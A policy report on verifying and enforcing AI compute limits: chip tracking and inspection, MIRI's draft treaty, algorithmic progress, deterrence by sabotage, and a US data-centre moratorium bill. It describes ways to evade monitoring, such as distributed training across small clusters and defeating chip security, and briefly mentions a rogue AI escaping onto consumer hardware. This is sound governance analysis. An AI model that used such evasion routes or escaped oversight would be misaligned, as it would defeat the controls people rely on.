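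On 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill is not yet law, but it probably will be, because Congress has passed that package every year for half a century. It would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

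Because of the word "or", an inventory could be used instead of a delay test, which gives evidence that doesn't rely on the owner's honesty. An inventory could be little more than the owner's own count, and if the Commerce Department accepts inventories of that kind, the law might add little to what Nvidia already does.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's decision to require tracking for foreign customers weakens the claim that it may be infeasible. The claim that it is untested still has some force, because tracking 100,000 chips with willing owners doesn't show whether it works against people who want to cheat.

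### Inspecting the chips

Nvidia visits some customers after delivery to check that chips are where they should be. Huang said in November that the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one". Even an accurate count shows only where the chips were on the day they were counted. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong, which is a good reason to use independent inspectors.

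In Shavit's design, inspectors would visit the site or have the server brought to a neutral place after its storage was removed to protect the owner's secrets. They would check the serial number, read a log of what the chip had been computing, and look for signs of tampering. He expects that a government with unlimited access to its own chips could defeat their built-in security. But most ways of doing so physically damage the chip, which an inspector would probably notice.

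Inspectors need to catch only one chip from a forbidden training run. If the run and the inspection period both last 30 days, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect simplifies to:

number of chips = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q × m)

Here p is the desired chance of detection, q is the share of the owner's chips used in the run, and m is the chance that a chip used in the run has logged evidence of it. Shavit assumes that each chip makes one log entry every ten days on average, so m is about 95 per cent over 30 days. An owner of 100,000 H100s would need about 3,800 of them, or 3.8 per cent, to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in that time at full speed. Inspectors would have to check about 63 chips every 30 days to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting such a run.

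Shavit's estimates for a full year, again for a 90 per cent chance, show how much easier large runs are to catch:

| Limit on a training run | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, owner with 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (the size of GPT-3's) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

A larger run uses more of the owner's chips, so each chip inspectors pick is more likely to have taken part. Log entries from the permitted part of a run don't show that it broke the limit, so the estimates apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit.

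Shavit's estimate for worldwide monitoring assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take some 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Inspection therefore looks practical if governments agree to it and the register is complete. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the world's total computing capacity, so doubling capacity would require twice as many inspectors to enforce the same limit. Better algorithms would also add to the work, because the limit would have to be lowered.

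### Why a busy chip reveals so little

Even if inspectors found every chip and could see that all of them were busy, they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, because training a model and running it can take the same number of operations. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, and running it takes about two. Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100s performs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text, or to process 30 trillion fragments for customers with the same model.

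Patterns in the chips' power use and in the traffic between them can help show what the chips are doing when totals do not. During training, the chips repeatedly stop to combine their results and update the weights, which affects both measurements. Baker and colleagues think such measurements may distinguish developing a model from running it for users, but not permitted training from forbidden training. Development is also becoming harder to tell apart from use, because much recent training has a model produce answers and learn from their scores. While the model is producing answers, the chips do the same work as when they serve customers.

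Shavit's solution is to make the chips keep evidence of their work. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip briefly freezes it and copies the part of the model weights in its memory.
2. The software reduces the copy to a short code, known as a hash, and saves the code for inspectors. Nobody can work back from the code to the weights, but the same weights always give the same code.
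3. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. Inspectors ask for the record that matches a code, and have parts of the training repeated to check that they lead to those weights.

Parts of this system are unfinished. Repeating a training run never gives exactly the same result, so inspectors need tests that allow for small differences but catch forged records. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which jobs should leave a record. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips. Inspectors could then verify only the chips that owners had agreed to have monitored, and a government planning a violation would use the others.

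### Several kinds of evidence at once

Baker and colleagues accept that any single method might fail, and propose up to six largely independent "layers" of evidence. One layer uses security features inside the chips, as Shavit's design does. Two use separate devices attached to the machines, and three rely on people.

Chip features give the most direct view of a computation, but their security record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. Some faults can't be fixed once the chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

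The separate devices avoid some of these problems because they can be simple and their makers can focus on security. One kind would record samples of the data passing between chips. These samples are useful only if they are unencrypted or the owner shares the key. The other kind would measure power use and similar signals, so that inspectors could check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. A precise check might need one device per chip, which would mean millions of them.

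Cheaper checks would leave a larger margin of error. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the computing done on a million H100s, the other 5 per cent would equal the work of 50,000 chips, which could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about 16 days. Baker and colleagues therefore think these devices would best suit the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms make even a small amount of unaccounted computing dangerous.

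The layers that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. They need no new technology, so governments could introduce them soonest. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models, and keeping that many people quiet would be difficult. But a violator might manage with a small, carefully chosen team, and will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

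Baker and colleagues conclude that each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but that the technical layers could probably be circumvented until research advances substantially. Their paper had not been peer reviewed, and much of the technology has never faced a serious attempt to defeat it. A government that wanted to monitor a rival next year would have to rely mainly on spies, informants and inspectors.

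### How much of the world's compute is visible

Fleet Intelligence runs on 100,000 chips, which gives a rough measure of how many report to a tracking system. Estimates cited by Baker and colleagues put Nvidia's H100 shipments at 500,000 in 2023 and between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024, so the monitored chips would be at most 5 per cent of that total. The share of all AI chips must be lower, since Nvidia has sold many more since then and other companies make them too.

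Many of the remaining chips are in well-known places. The large American cloud companies advertise their data centres, and a government could ask what is inside. The new requirement for neoclouds does not apply to these companies, or to clusters that developers own and use themselves. Smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips are the hardest to count, and an authority worried about a secret project would most want to find those.

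Monitoring would be little help against a rogue AI that had already escaped. Shavit points out that people can copy a finished model without being detected and run it on consumer graphics cards. He deliberately excludes such hardware from his system, and says that policing individuals' computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

### Privacy, trade secrets and abuse

The more closely inspectors can examine the computing, the more trade secrets and private data they could steal. Location tests carry less risk. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, claims that these tests protect privacy and don't allow government surveillance. That claim is reasonable for a simple delay test, which reveals only roughly where a chip is, but software that also reports on the condition and use of a company's machines reveals more.

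Nvidia's best-known objection is that hackers could also use any remote access built into its chips. In August 2025 it opposed both "kill switches", which would disable chips remotely, and secret ways into them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). The objection has less force against a delay test, which needs only a chip that can prove its identity and gives the tester no control over it.

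For closer inspections, Baker and colleagues propose that the parties develop simple monitoring devices together and publish the designs. Each side could take random samples apart to look for hidden functions, and the data centre's owner could physically limit what the devices transmit. Inspectors who have to repeat part of a training run could use a small cluster that they supply and guard, while the owner controls what information leaves the building. Chips that run only with permission would be the most open to abuse, so several parties should have to approve any decision to block them.

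These safeguards would suit two rival governments, which have the experts and the motive to check each other's equipment. A company has much less power to resist its own government. If officials wanted to use the monitoring to favour a friendly developer or watch a critic, the company could not take their devices apart or refuse them entry unless the law gave it that right. Domestic monitoring would therefore need courts or independent auditors to check the government's conduct, as a rival government would under an international agreement.

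## Setting and enforcing a cap on AI training

A training cap would forbid anyone from using more than a set amount of computation to train a model. It could stop developers from building a dangerous system while leaving today's AI services running. But a fixed cap would become less effective every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. The United States and China would also each need to be confident that the other was obeying the cap.

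### Limits in FLOP, chips and megawatts

A limit in FLOP applies to a model, a limit in chips applies to a cluster, and a limit in megawatts applies to a building. Under a limit on chips or megawatts, a developer can still train a large model by training it for longer.

The table shows how long the wait would be if an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, overheads included. (At the 30 per cent used earlier, every time would be a third longer.)

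| Cluster | Power | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 22 kilowatts | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.4 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 14,000 H100s | 20 megawatts | 30 minutes | 2 days | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 140 megawatts | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

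A site just below the House moratorium bill's limit of 20 megawatts, with some 14,000 H100s, could train a model past the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three weeks. With chips that did twice as much work per watt, it would need about ten days, so a limit in megawatts allows more training as chips become more efficient, unless legislators keep lowering it. The advantage of such a limit is that an inspector can check compliance by reading an electricity meter.

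A limit set in H100-equivalents doesn't loosen in this way, because a faster chip counts for more. One bill in the U.S. Congress defines a "covered data center" as a set of machines in one place with a maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations. If that means operations per second, it is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The 14,000-chip site would fall outside the definition, although it could train a larger model than most in use in 2025.

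A FLOP limit is the hardest kind to check, but regulators can combine it with a limit on chips, so that anyone with enough hardware to break the cap quickly has to accept inspection.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by the MIRI team that wants a coalition to control the chip supply. It contains 15 draft articles, most of them modelled on arms-control treaties. The team says its members are not experts in international law and that its numbers are best guesses. The agreement would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

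The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so Scher and colleagues use computation as a proxy. If a developer exceeds the computation limits without permission, the other countries may assume it is trying to build superintelligence.

Article IV sets these limits:

- Anyone may carry out a training run of less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities.
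- For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report its code, data and expected computation in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.
- Post-training, which means further training of a finished model, is illegal above 10²³ FLOP. This covers any new training of a model that existed before the agreement.

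The commentary on Article IV describes the middle band as requiring reports but not approval, which contradicts the article. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, follows the article. The difference matters to a university or small company, which could begin work after sending a report but might wait a long time if two rival governments had to agree first. The new technical body administering the rules could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

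The ban starts a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues expect models below the limit to be safe as long as algorithms stay as they were that year. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit. People could keep using these, since the weights of many are free to download and no government could recall every copy. The lower limit on post-training is meant to prevent large improvements to them.

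The draft counts each operation at its 16-bit equivalent or at face value, whichever gives the larger total, so a developer can't evade the cap by using lower-precision numbers. It is less clear about repeated training, because Article IV limits "any post-training run" but does not add up successive runs on one model. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would total 9 × 10²³, close to the level at which the draft bans training new models. Inspectors could refuse to approve such a series, but a limit on the total would be safer.

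The limit on hardware is much stricter than anything in current law. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

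Scher and colleagues make a more cautious estimate than the table above by assuming that the chips use faster 8-bit arithmetic and run at 50 per cent of full speed. On those assumptions, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days and the banned level in two years. The 16-chip exemption therefore slows a secret violation but doesn't stop a group willing to wait that long.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. The authorities would therefore depend on sales records and informants to enforce the 16-chip limit.

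The draft would let people keep using existing models, but only on chips that inspectors can verify. Operators of monitored facilities would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could check well enough. Methods for checking chip use are still immature, so in the first years this rule could interrupt far more ordinary AI services than the training ban would.

### How other texts draw the line

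*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban at the same 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹, which a single H100 could reach in about a month. The treaty is harsher on existing models because it would ban possessing or using any system above the cap, including GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A possession ban was easier to imagine in 2023, when only a few companies held such models.

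Miotti counts FLOP in 32-bit numbers and gives no conversion for the 16-bit numbers that most developers use, so a developer could argue that its training hardly counts toward the cap. He also leaves enforcement largely to later negotiation. Countries would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council and negotiate in good faith to create an agency. But his draft usefully requires every country to test its emergency plans regularly, and to show that it can stop a training run at the cap or withdraw customers' access to a dangerous model. MIRI's articles lack this requirement in this form.

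The EU's AI Act sets a higher threshold but a much weaker rule. It presumes that a model could pose a risk to society as a whole if the cumulative computation that goes into it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the rule doesn't stop it from training a larger model. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed this threshold by 2025.

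In the United States, Senate bill S. 2938 would apply federal evaluation to AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is 100 times MIRI's limit, so the bill would leave almost everything MIRI wants to ban unevaluated. If the Secretary of Energy proposed a different definition of these systems, Congress could later approve it, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation.

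The sponsors' summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act gives no compute threshold. Sanders and Casar would ban AI systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition, closer to MIRI's, covers systems able to disempower humanity or overthrow the US government. A new cabinet-level agency would supervise the destruction of banned systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

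The first definition may cover existing systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day the bill was announced. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI with human-level ability at most intellectual tasks. If he is right, the agency might have to order a commercial product destroyed. A court would have to decide what "match" and "broad range" mean, whereas under a FLOP limit it would only have to check a number.

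Sanders presents the bill partly as a way to make companies keep their promises. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each pledged to stop or pause development if their technology outgrew their ability to keep it safe. The bill would bind only companies under American jurisdiction, though it would make an international ban the aim of US foreign policy. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, ending the pause.

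### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

A cap limits the computation used to train a model, but the danger comes from the model's abilities, and better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a developer needs only 1/*g*ᵗ of the original computation to get the same result. A tenth of the original computation is enough after log 10 ÷ log *g* years.

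Scher and colleagues take their threefold yearly gain from a 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and others. The table also shows a sixteenfold gain, an assumption about what might happen if AI systems took over much of the research. The last two columns show how small a cluster inspectors would have to monitor to keep the initial protection of a 16-H100 limit.

| Yearly gain | 10²³ FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ after | 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ after | Cluster to monitor after one year | Cluster to monitor after three years |
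|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5 H100s | 0.6 of an H100 |
| Sixteenfold | 10 months | 20 months | 1 H100 | 0.004 of an H100 |

Most consumer computers have between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, according to MIRI. With threefold annual gains, the limit on clusters would fall to a fifth of an H100 after four years, so inspectors would have to monitor people's home computers. With sixteenfold gains, this would happen in less than two years. Scher and colleagues accept this and conclude that no tolerable inspection system could work for more than a few years at such rates of progress.

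DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check on the threefold figure. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, was at least as capable, and was trained with less than a sixth of the computation outsiders estimate for GPT-4. A sixfold to sevenfold gain in efficiency over 21 months is about threefold a year. This is only one pair of models, and the estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain. But the comparison probably understates the gain, because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

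Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate hides. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Regulators could plan for a steady threefold yearly gain by lowering the cap each year, but they could do much less about a sudden jump, particularly if the inventor kept it secret.

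Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level at which they expect danger, which leaves some room for error, but nobody knows how much. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If dangerous abilities first appear at 10²⁷ FLOP with the algorithms of 2025, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep developers from reaching them for about six years. If they first appear at 10²⁵ FLOP, the cap would delay them for about two years.

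### Training spread across many sites

The 16-chip exemption depends on small clusters staying separate. A developer with 100 clusters of 16 H100s, which would cost about $50 million in total at 2025 prices, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if the clusters worked together efficiently. Each site would draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes. MIRI's draft would treat the 100 sites as one illegal cluster, because its definition of a cluster includes any chips networked to perform a job together. However, it would be difficult to discover that the sites were connected.

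Slow connections between sites make this kind of training harder. For example, a model with 50 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 100 gigabytes, and a connection of 1 gigabit a second would need about 13 minutes to send a full copy. In ordinary training the chips combine their results after every step, often within seconds, so waiting 13 minutes each time would make training impractically slow. But if each cluster worked alone for six hours between exchanges, sending the weights would take up only about 4 per cent of the time.

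With this method, the copies diverge while they train separately, which may make the combined model worse. Research on distributed training aims to reduce that loss and the amount of data the clusters exchange, so MIRI's draft would restrict it. The cap still has some use today, because the violator has to acquire 1,600 chips and hide 100 sites, but distributed training makes it harder to find the violation by looking for large buildings.

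### More computing after training

A cap on training leaves developers free to use more computation when they run a model. A model can work through a problem at length before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best one. If a model with 50 billion weights wrote 1,000 attempts of 10,000 text fragments each, it would need about 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of MIRI's training limit. One H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed would take about 40 minutes to do this.

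Extra computation after training weakens the cap most in work such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check which of a model's attempts is right. It helps less where nobody can recognise a good answer. The gains also depend on how able the model was to begin with, so a cap on training still limits what extra computation can achieve.

MIRI's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Regulators would have to decide whether to count the operations used to generate the attempts or only those used to update the model's weights. If they left out the attempts, a developer could do much of the computation for training without it counting toward the cap.

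The draft has a more serious problem with models that are already dangerous to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously able to help much in creating superintelligence. They acknowledged that if models could do this, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive monitoring. Developers have since released much stronger models, including Astra, so that judgement is now too out of date to base policy on. A cap adopted today would leave those models in use, and checking what people ask them to do is harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

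### Lowering the cap and restricting research

The obvious way to offset better algorithms is to lower the cap. Miotti proposes that countries review it at least once a year. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Either country could therefore block the extension of a lower cap that hurt its own developers.

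Even with full agreement, lowering the cap works only until inspectors can no longer find the clusters it applies to. Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow the progress itself. Article VIII would restrict research that:

- greatly improves the training of general-purpose AI or reduces the computation it needs;
- lets developers train across many sites outside inspection;
- explores approaches to AI other than machine learning;
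- improves the chips used for AI, or the methods of making them.

The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Countries could not fund, publish or teach the banned research. The draft would permit research for particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate models, as long as it did not advance general abilities.

Scher and colleagues argue that a research ban is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also pay researchers to do something else, as a centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists. Most researchers want legal, well-paid work, so a ban would probably slow progress a good deal even if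 some violations went undetected.

Enforcement would be weaker against the discoveries that could most undermine the cap. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the subject. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop an alternative approach to AI. Existing AI models can also help with such research, and interviews with staff would not reveal everything a model had worked on. Governments could not withdraw a better algorithm from circulation once someone had published it.

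The ban would also restrict speech in a way that American courts have never clearly accepted. Its closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the Act's secrecy rule. An algorithm for training chatbots has many more harmless uses than a bomb design, so a ban on publishing it would be harder to defend.

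A cap on AI training either expires within a few years or depends on policing research. A few years could still be useful if governments spent them developing inspection methods or researchers spent them making AI safer. Scher and colleagues reject this shorter pause because they doubt that researchers could make AI safe in time, even with help from AI. They say that letting AI do the safety research "might" work, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

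### Enforcing the cap between rivals

MIRI's draft gives the main decisions to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Other countries could join the agreement without gaining a vote. The technical body would handle the daily work of registering chips and approving training, under a director whom the two governments appoint together. Each government would also gather its own intelligence to check on the other.

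A country that suspected a violation could demand an explanation, which the other country would have five days to provide. The first country could then request a challenge inspection, and the other would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model their inspections, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

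The complaints procedure is also slow relative to how fast a large cluster can compute. A million H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in the six days that an explanation and a prompt inspection might take. Resident inspectors could notice a forbidden run at a declared data centre within hours, so they would matter far more there than the complaints procedure. The procedure would be useful mainly for hidden sites, which should be smaller.

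If the Council confirmed a violation, it could order more monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. Either of the Council's two members could use the same consensus rule to block such a finding against itself. Article XII therefore lets any country with credible evidence act alone, using the same measures the coalition would use against outsiders, from sanctions to cyberattacks and military force. In an emergency, the country could attack without trying sanctions first. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The coalition's other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

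A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to remove or disable its large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment first. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack the project. North Korea's nuclear programme showed that sanctions may not stop a determined country, and a nuclear-armed great power would have even less reason to comply. The United States and China would stay in the agreement only as long as both preferred it to a race.

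*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a country's own interest under some conditions. An example with invented numbers shows how this might work. A shared pause is worth 0, winning the race 1, losing it −1, and a catastrophe −10 for everyone. Racing carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe.

If its rival pauses, a country that races can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so it does better to pause as well. If its rival races, it can expect −2.8 by staying out and −2 by joining on equal terms, because its chances of winning and losing then cancel out. Inspection matters so much to the cap because each country would keep a pause if it trusted the other to keep it, but would race if it thought the other was racing.

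The result also depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. With these values, a country that put the risk below about 9 per cent would break a pause even if verification were perfect. MIRI expects leaders to agree to a halt once they understand the risk. They might, but they would have to accept an estimate on which experts still disagree widely, and the side that was ahead might favour a low estimate out of self-interest.

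### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of attack could restrain AI development without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance, and that a government that foresaw this would avoid starting such a project.

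Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of responses that begins with espionage and covert sabotage. It then escalates to overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally attacks on many data centres or threats to assets unrelated to AI. Governments would explain the ladder to one another so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war. They would also build large AI data centres far from cities and coordinate to spare those that only serve consumers. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a moratorium without the threat of force would fail, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

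Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show that these buildings are vulnerable and that attacks on them harm bystanders. But the strikes are weak evidence about deterrence between nuclear powers, because the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain had no comparable means of retaliation.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think this kind of standoff may arise by default. They argue that it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and sabotage it, and that governments could deliberately improve both abilities. But algorithmic progress would weaken MAIM as it weakens a cap, because a rival can watch and bomb a building with 100,000 chips but may never find a project that needs only a few hundred.

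*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) objects to the nuclear analogy and uses a formula to show the difference. Let π be the chance that a surprise attack destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. A nuclear power gains from striking first only if it values victory at more than:

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 10, an attack with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the attacker values victory at more than 120. If the chance falls to one in ten, victory must be worth more than 1,000. Nuclear powers therefore discourage attack by making sure that enough of their weapons would survive to strike back. The paper assumes that a country with advanced AI under its control would dominate its rivals completely, leaving them unable to strike back. If that country lost control of the AI,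 its rivals would suffer too.

That objection is less damaging to MAIM than it seems, because MAIM relies on sabotaging the project before it succeeds. But it does show how much MAIM depends on timing. A nuclear power can confirm that an attack has happened before it retaliates, while a country that waits for proof that its rival has superintelligence may have waited too long. That gives it a reason to attack on weak evidence.

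An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. On this view, uncertainty about when to attack makes miscalculation more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. An official who doesn't know that an attack on a data centre is supposed to be limited may respond as if it were the first move in a war. The paper also expects the arrangement to be temporary because chips and algorithms will keep improving, but it acknowledges that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

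Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable countries would be likely to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. They argue that governments should make this existing danger more predictable. That is reasonable, but it supports clear limits and regular communication more strongly than it supports the threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which Mazarr wrote for a RAND project, proposes that the two powers rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and better resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

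MIRI's draft combines the two approaches. Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as central to their agreement, and Article XII authorises most of the attacks on the MAIM ladder. The agreement would make a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP a clear violation, so governments would not have to guess how advanced a project could become before a rival attacked it. Inspectors could often settle a suspicion before anyone acted on it. But if a suspected site was hidden and the Council refused an inspection, the two governments would be back in the situation that MAIM's critics fear.

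### How close the United States and China are to a cap

A binding cap would require far more trust than the two governments have shown. In 2024 they agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but this required neither to give up anything it wanted to build. Their current trade truce is fragile, and the American rule on renting chips has strained it further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still saw no political will for their proposal when they republished it in conference proceedings in July.

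Limiting AI has some public support in the United States. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Sceptics doubt that China would stop. In the paper's account, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to a plan to build superintelligence, announced by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba and backed by more than $53 billion of investment. But this is one company's plan, and the Chinese government could overrule it, much as it has restricted imports of Nvidia's chips against the apparent wishes of Chinese buyers.

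MIRI proposes reaching a cap in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for attacks such as hacking power grids, and would start tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only after testing inspection methods together. Advance notice of training runs would be a better early test than a joint promise, because each government could check the other's reports against its own intelligence.

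## Stopping the construction of new data centres

A ban on building data centres is much easier to check than a cap on training, because large construction sites are hard to hide, whereas checking a cap requires inspectors who can tell what chips are computing. One government can also impose a ban without a rival's consent. Many American voters support the idea, though mostly for reasons unrelated to rogue AI.

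### What the federal bill covers

Sanders's AI Data Center Moratorium Act is S. 4214 in the Senate, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced matching provisions in the House as H.R. 9442 in June. News reports often reduce the bill to a limit of 20 megawatts. The text published by the U.S. Senate contains two separate tests, and meeting either is enough:

- The operator uses the site to develop or run AI models "at scale", however little power it draws.
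- The site has a capacity above 20 megawatts and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

The bill does not define "at scale", so the first test might cover a university cluster or only the largest commercial sites. The second is narrower than the news reports suggest. A 30-megawatt building of ordinary air-cooled servers would fall outside it if the racks were not too dense. A rack that can power two of the eight-chip H100 systems described earlier is dense enough to count, because together they draw 20.4 kilowatts. Adjoining sites under common control count as one, which prevents a developer from dividing a campus into 19-megawatt pieces.

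Work on these sites could not begin or "proceed", so builders would have to abandon half-finished data centres. The ban also applies to "upgrading" existing ones, a term the bill doesn't define either. Its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, which suggests that replacing old chips with faster ones would be an illegal upgrade. The sponsors describe a milder ban. The heading in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* mentions only new data centres, and *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, refers to the "expansion" of existing ones. A company could argue that putting new chips in an old building is not an expansion, and a court would have to decide.

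The moratorium has no end date. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centres do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- affected communities can reject a data centre, and those that go ahead create union jobs and receive no subsidy.

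One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. The environmental condition may be impossible to meet if taken literally, since almost any large building does some harm. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium by an ordinary law whether or not the conditions were met, so they would bind it only politically.

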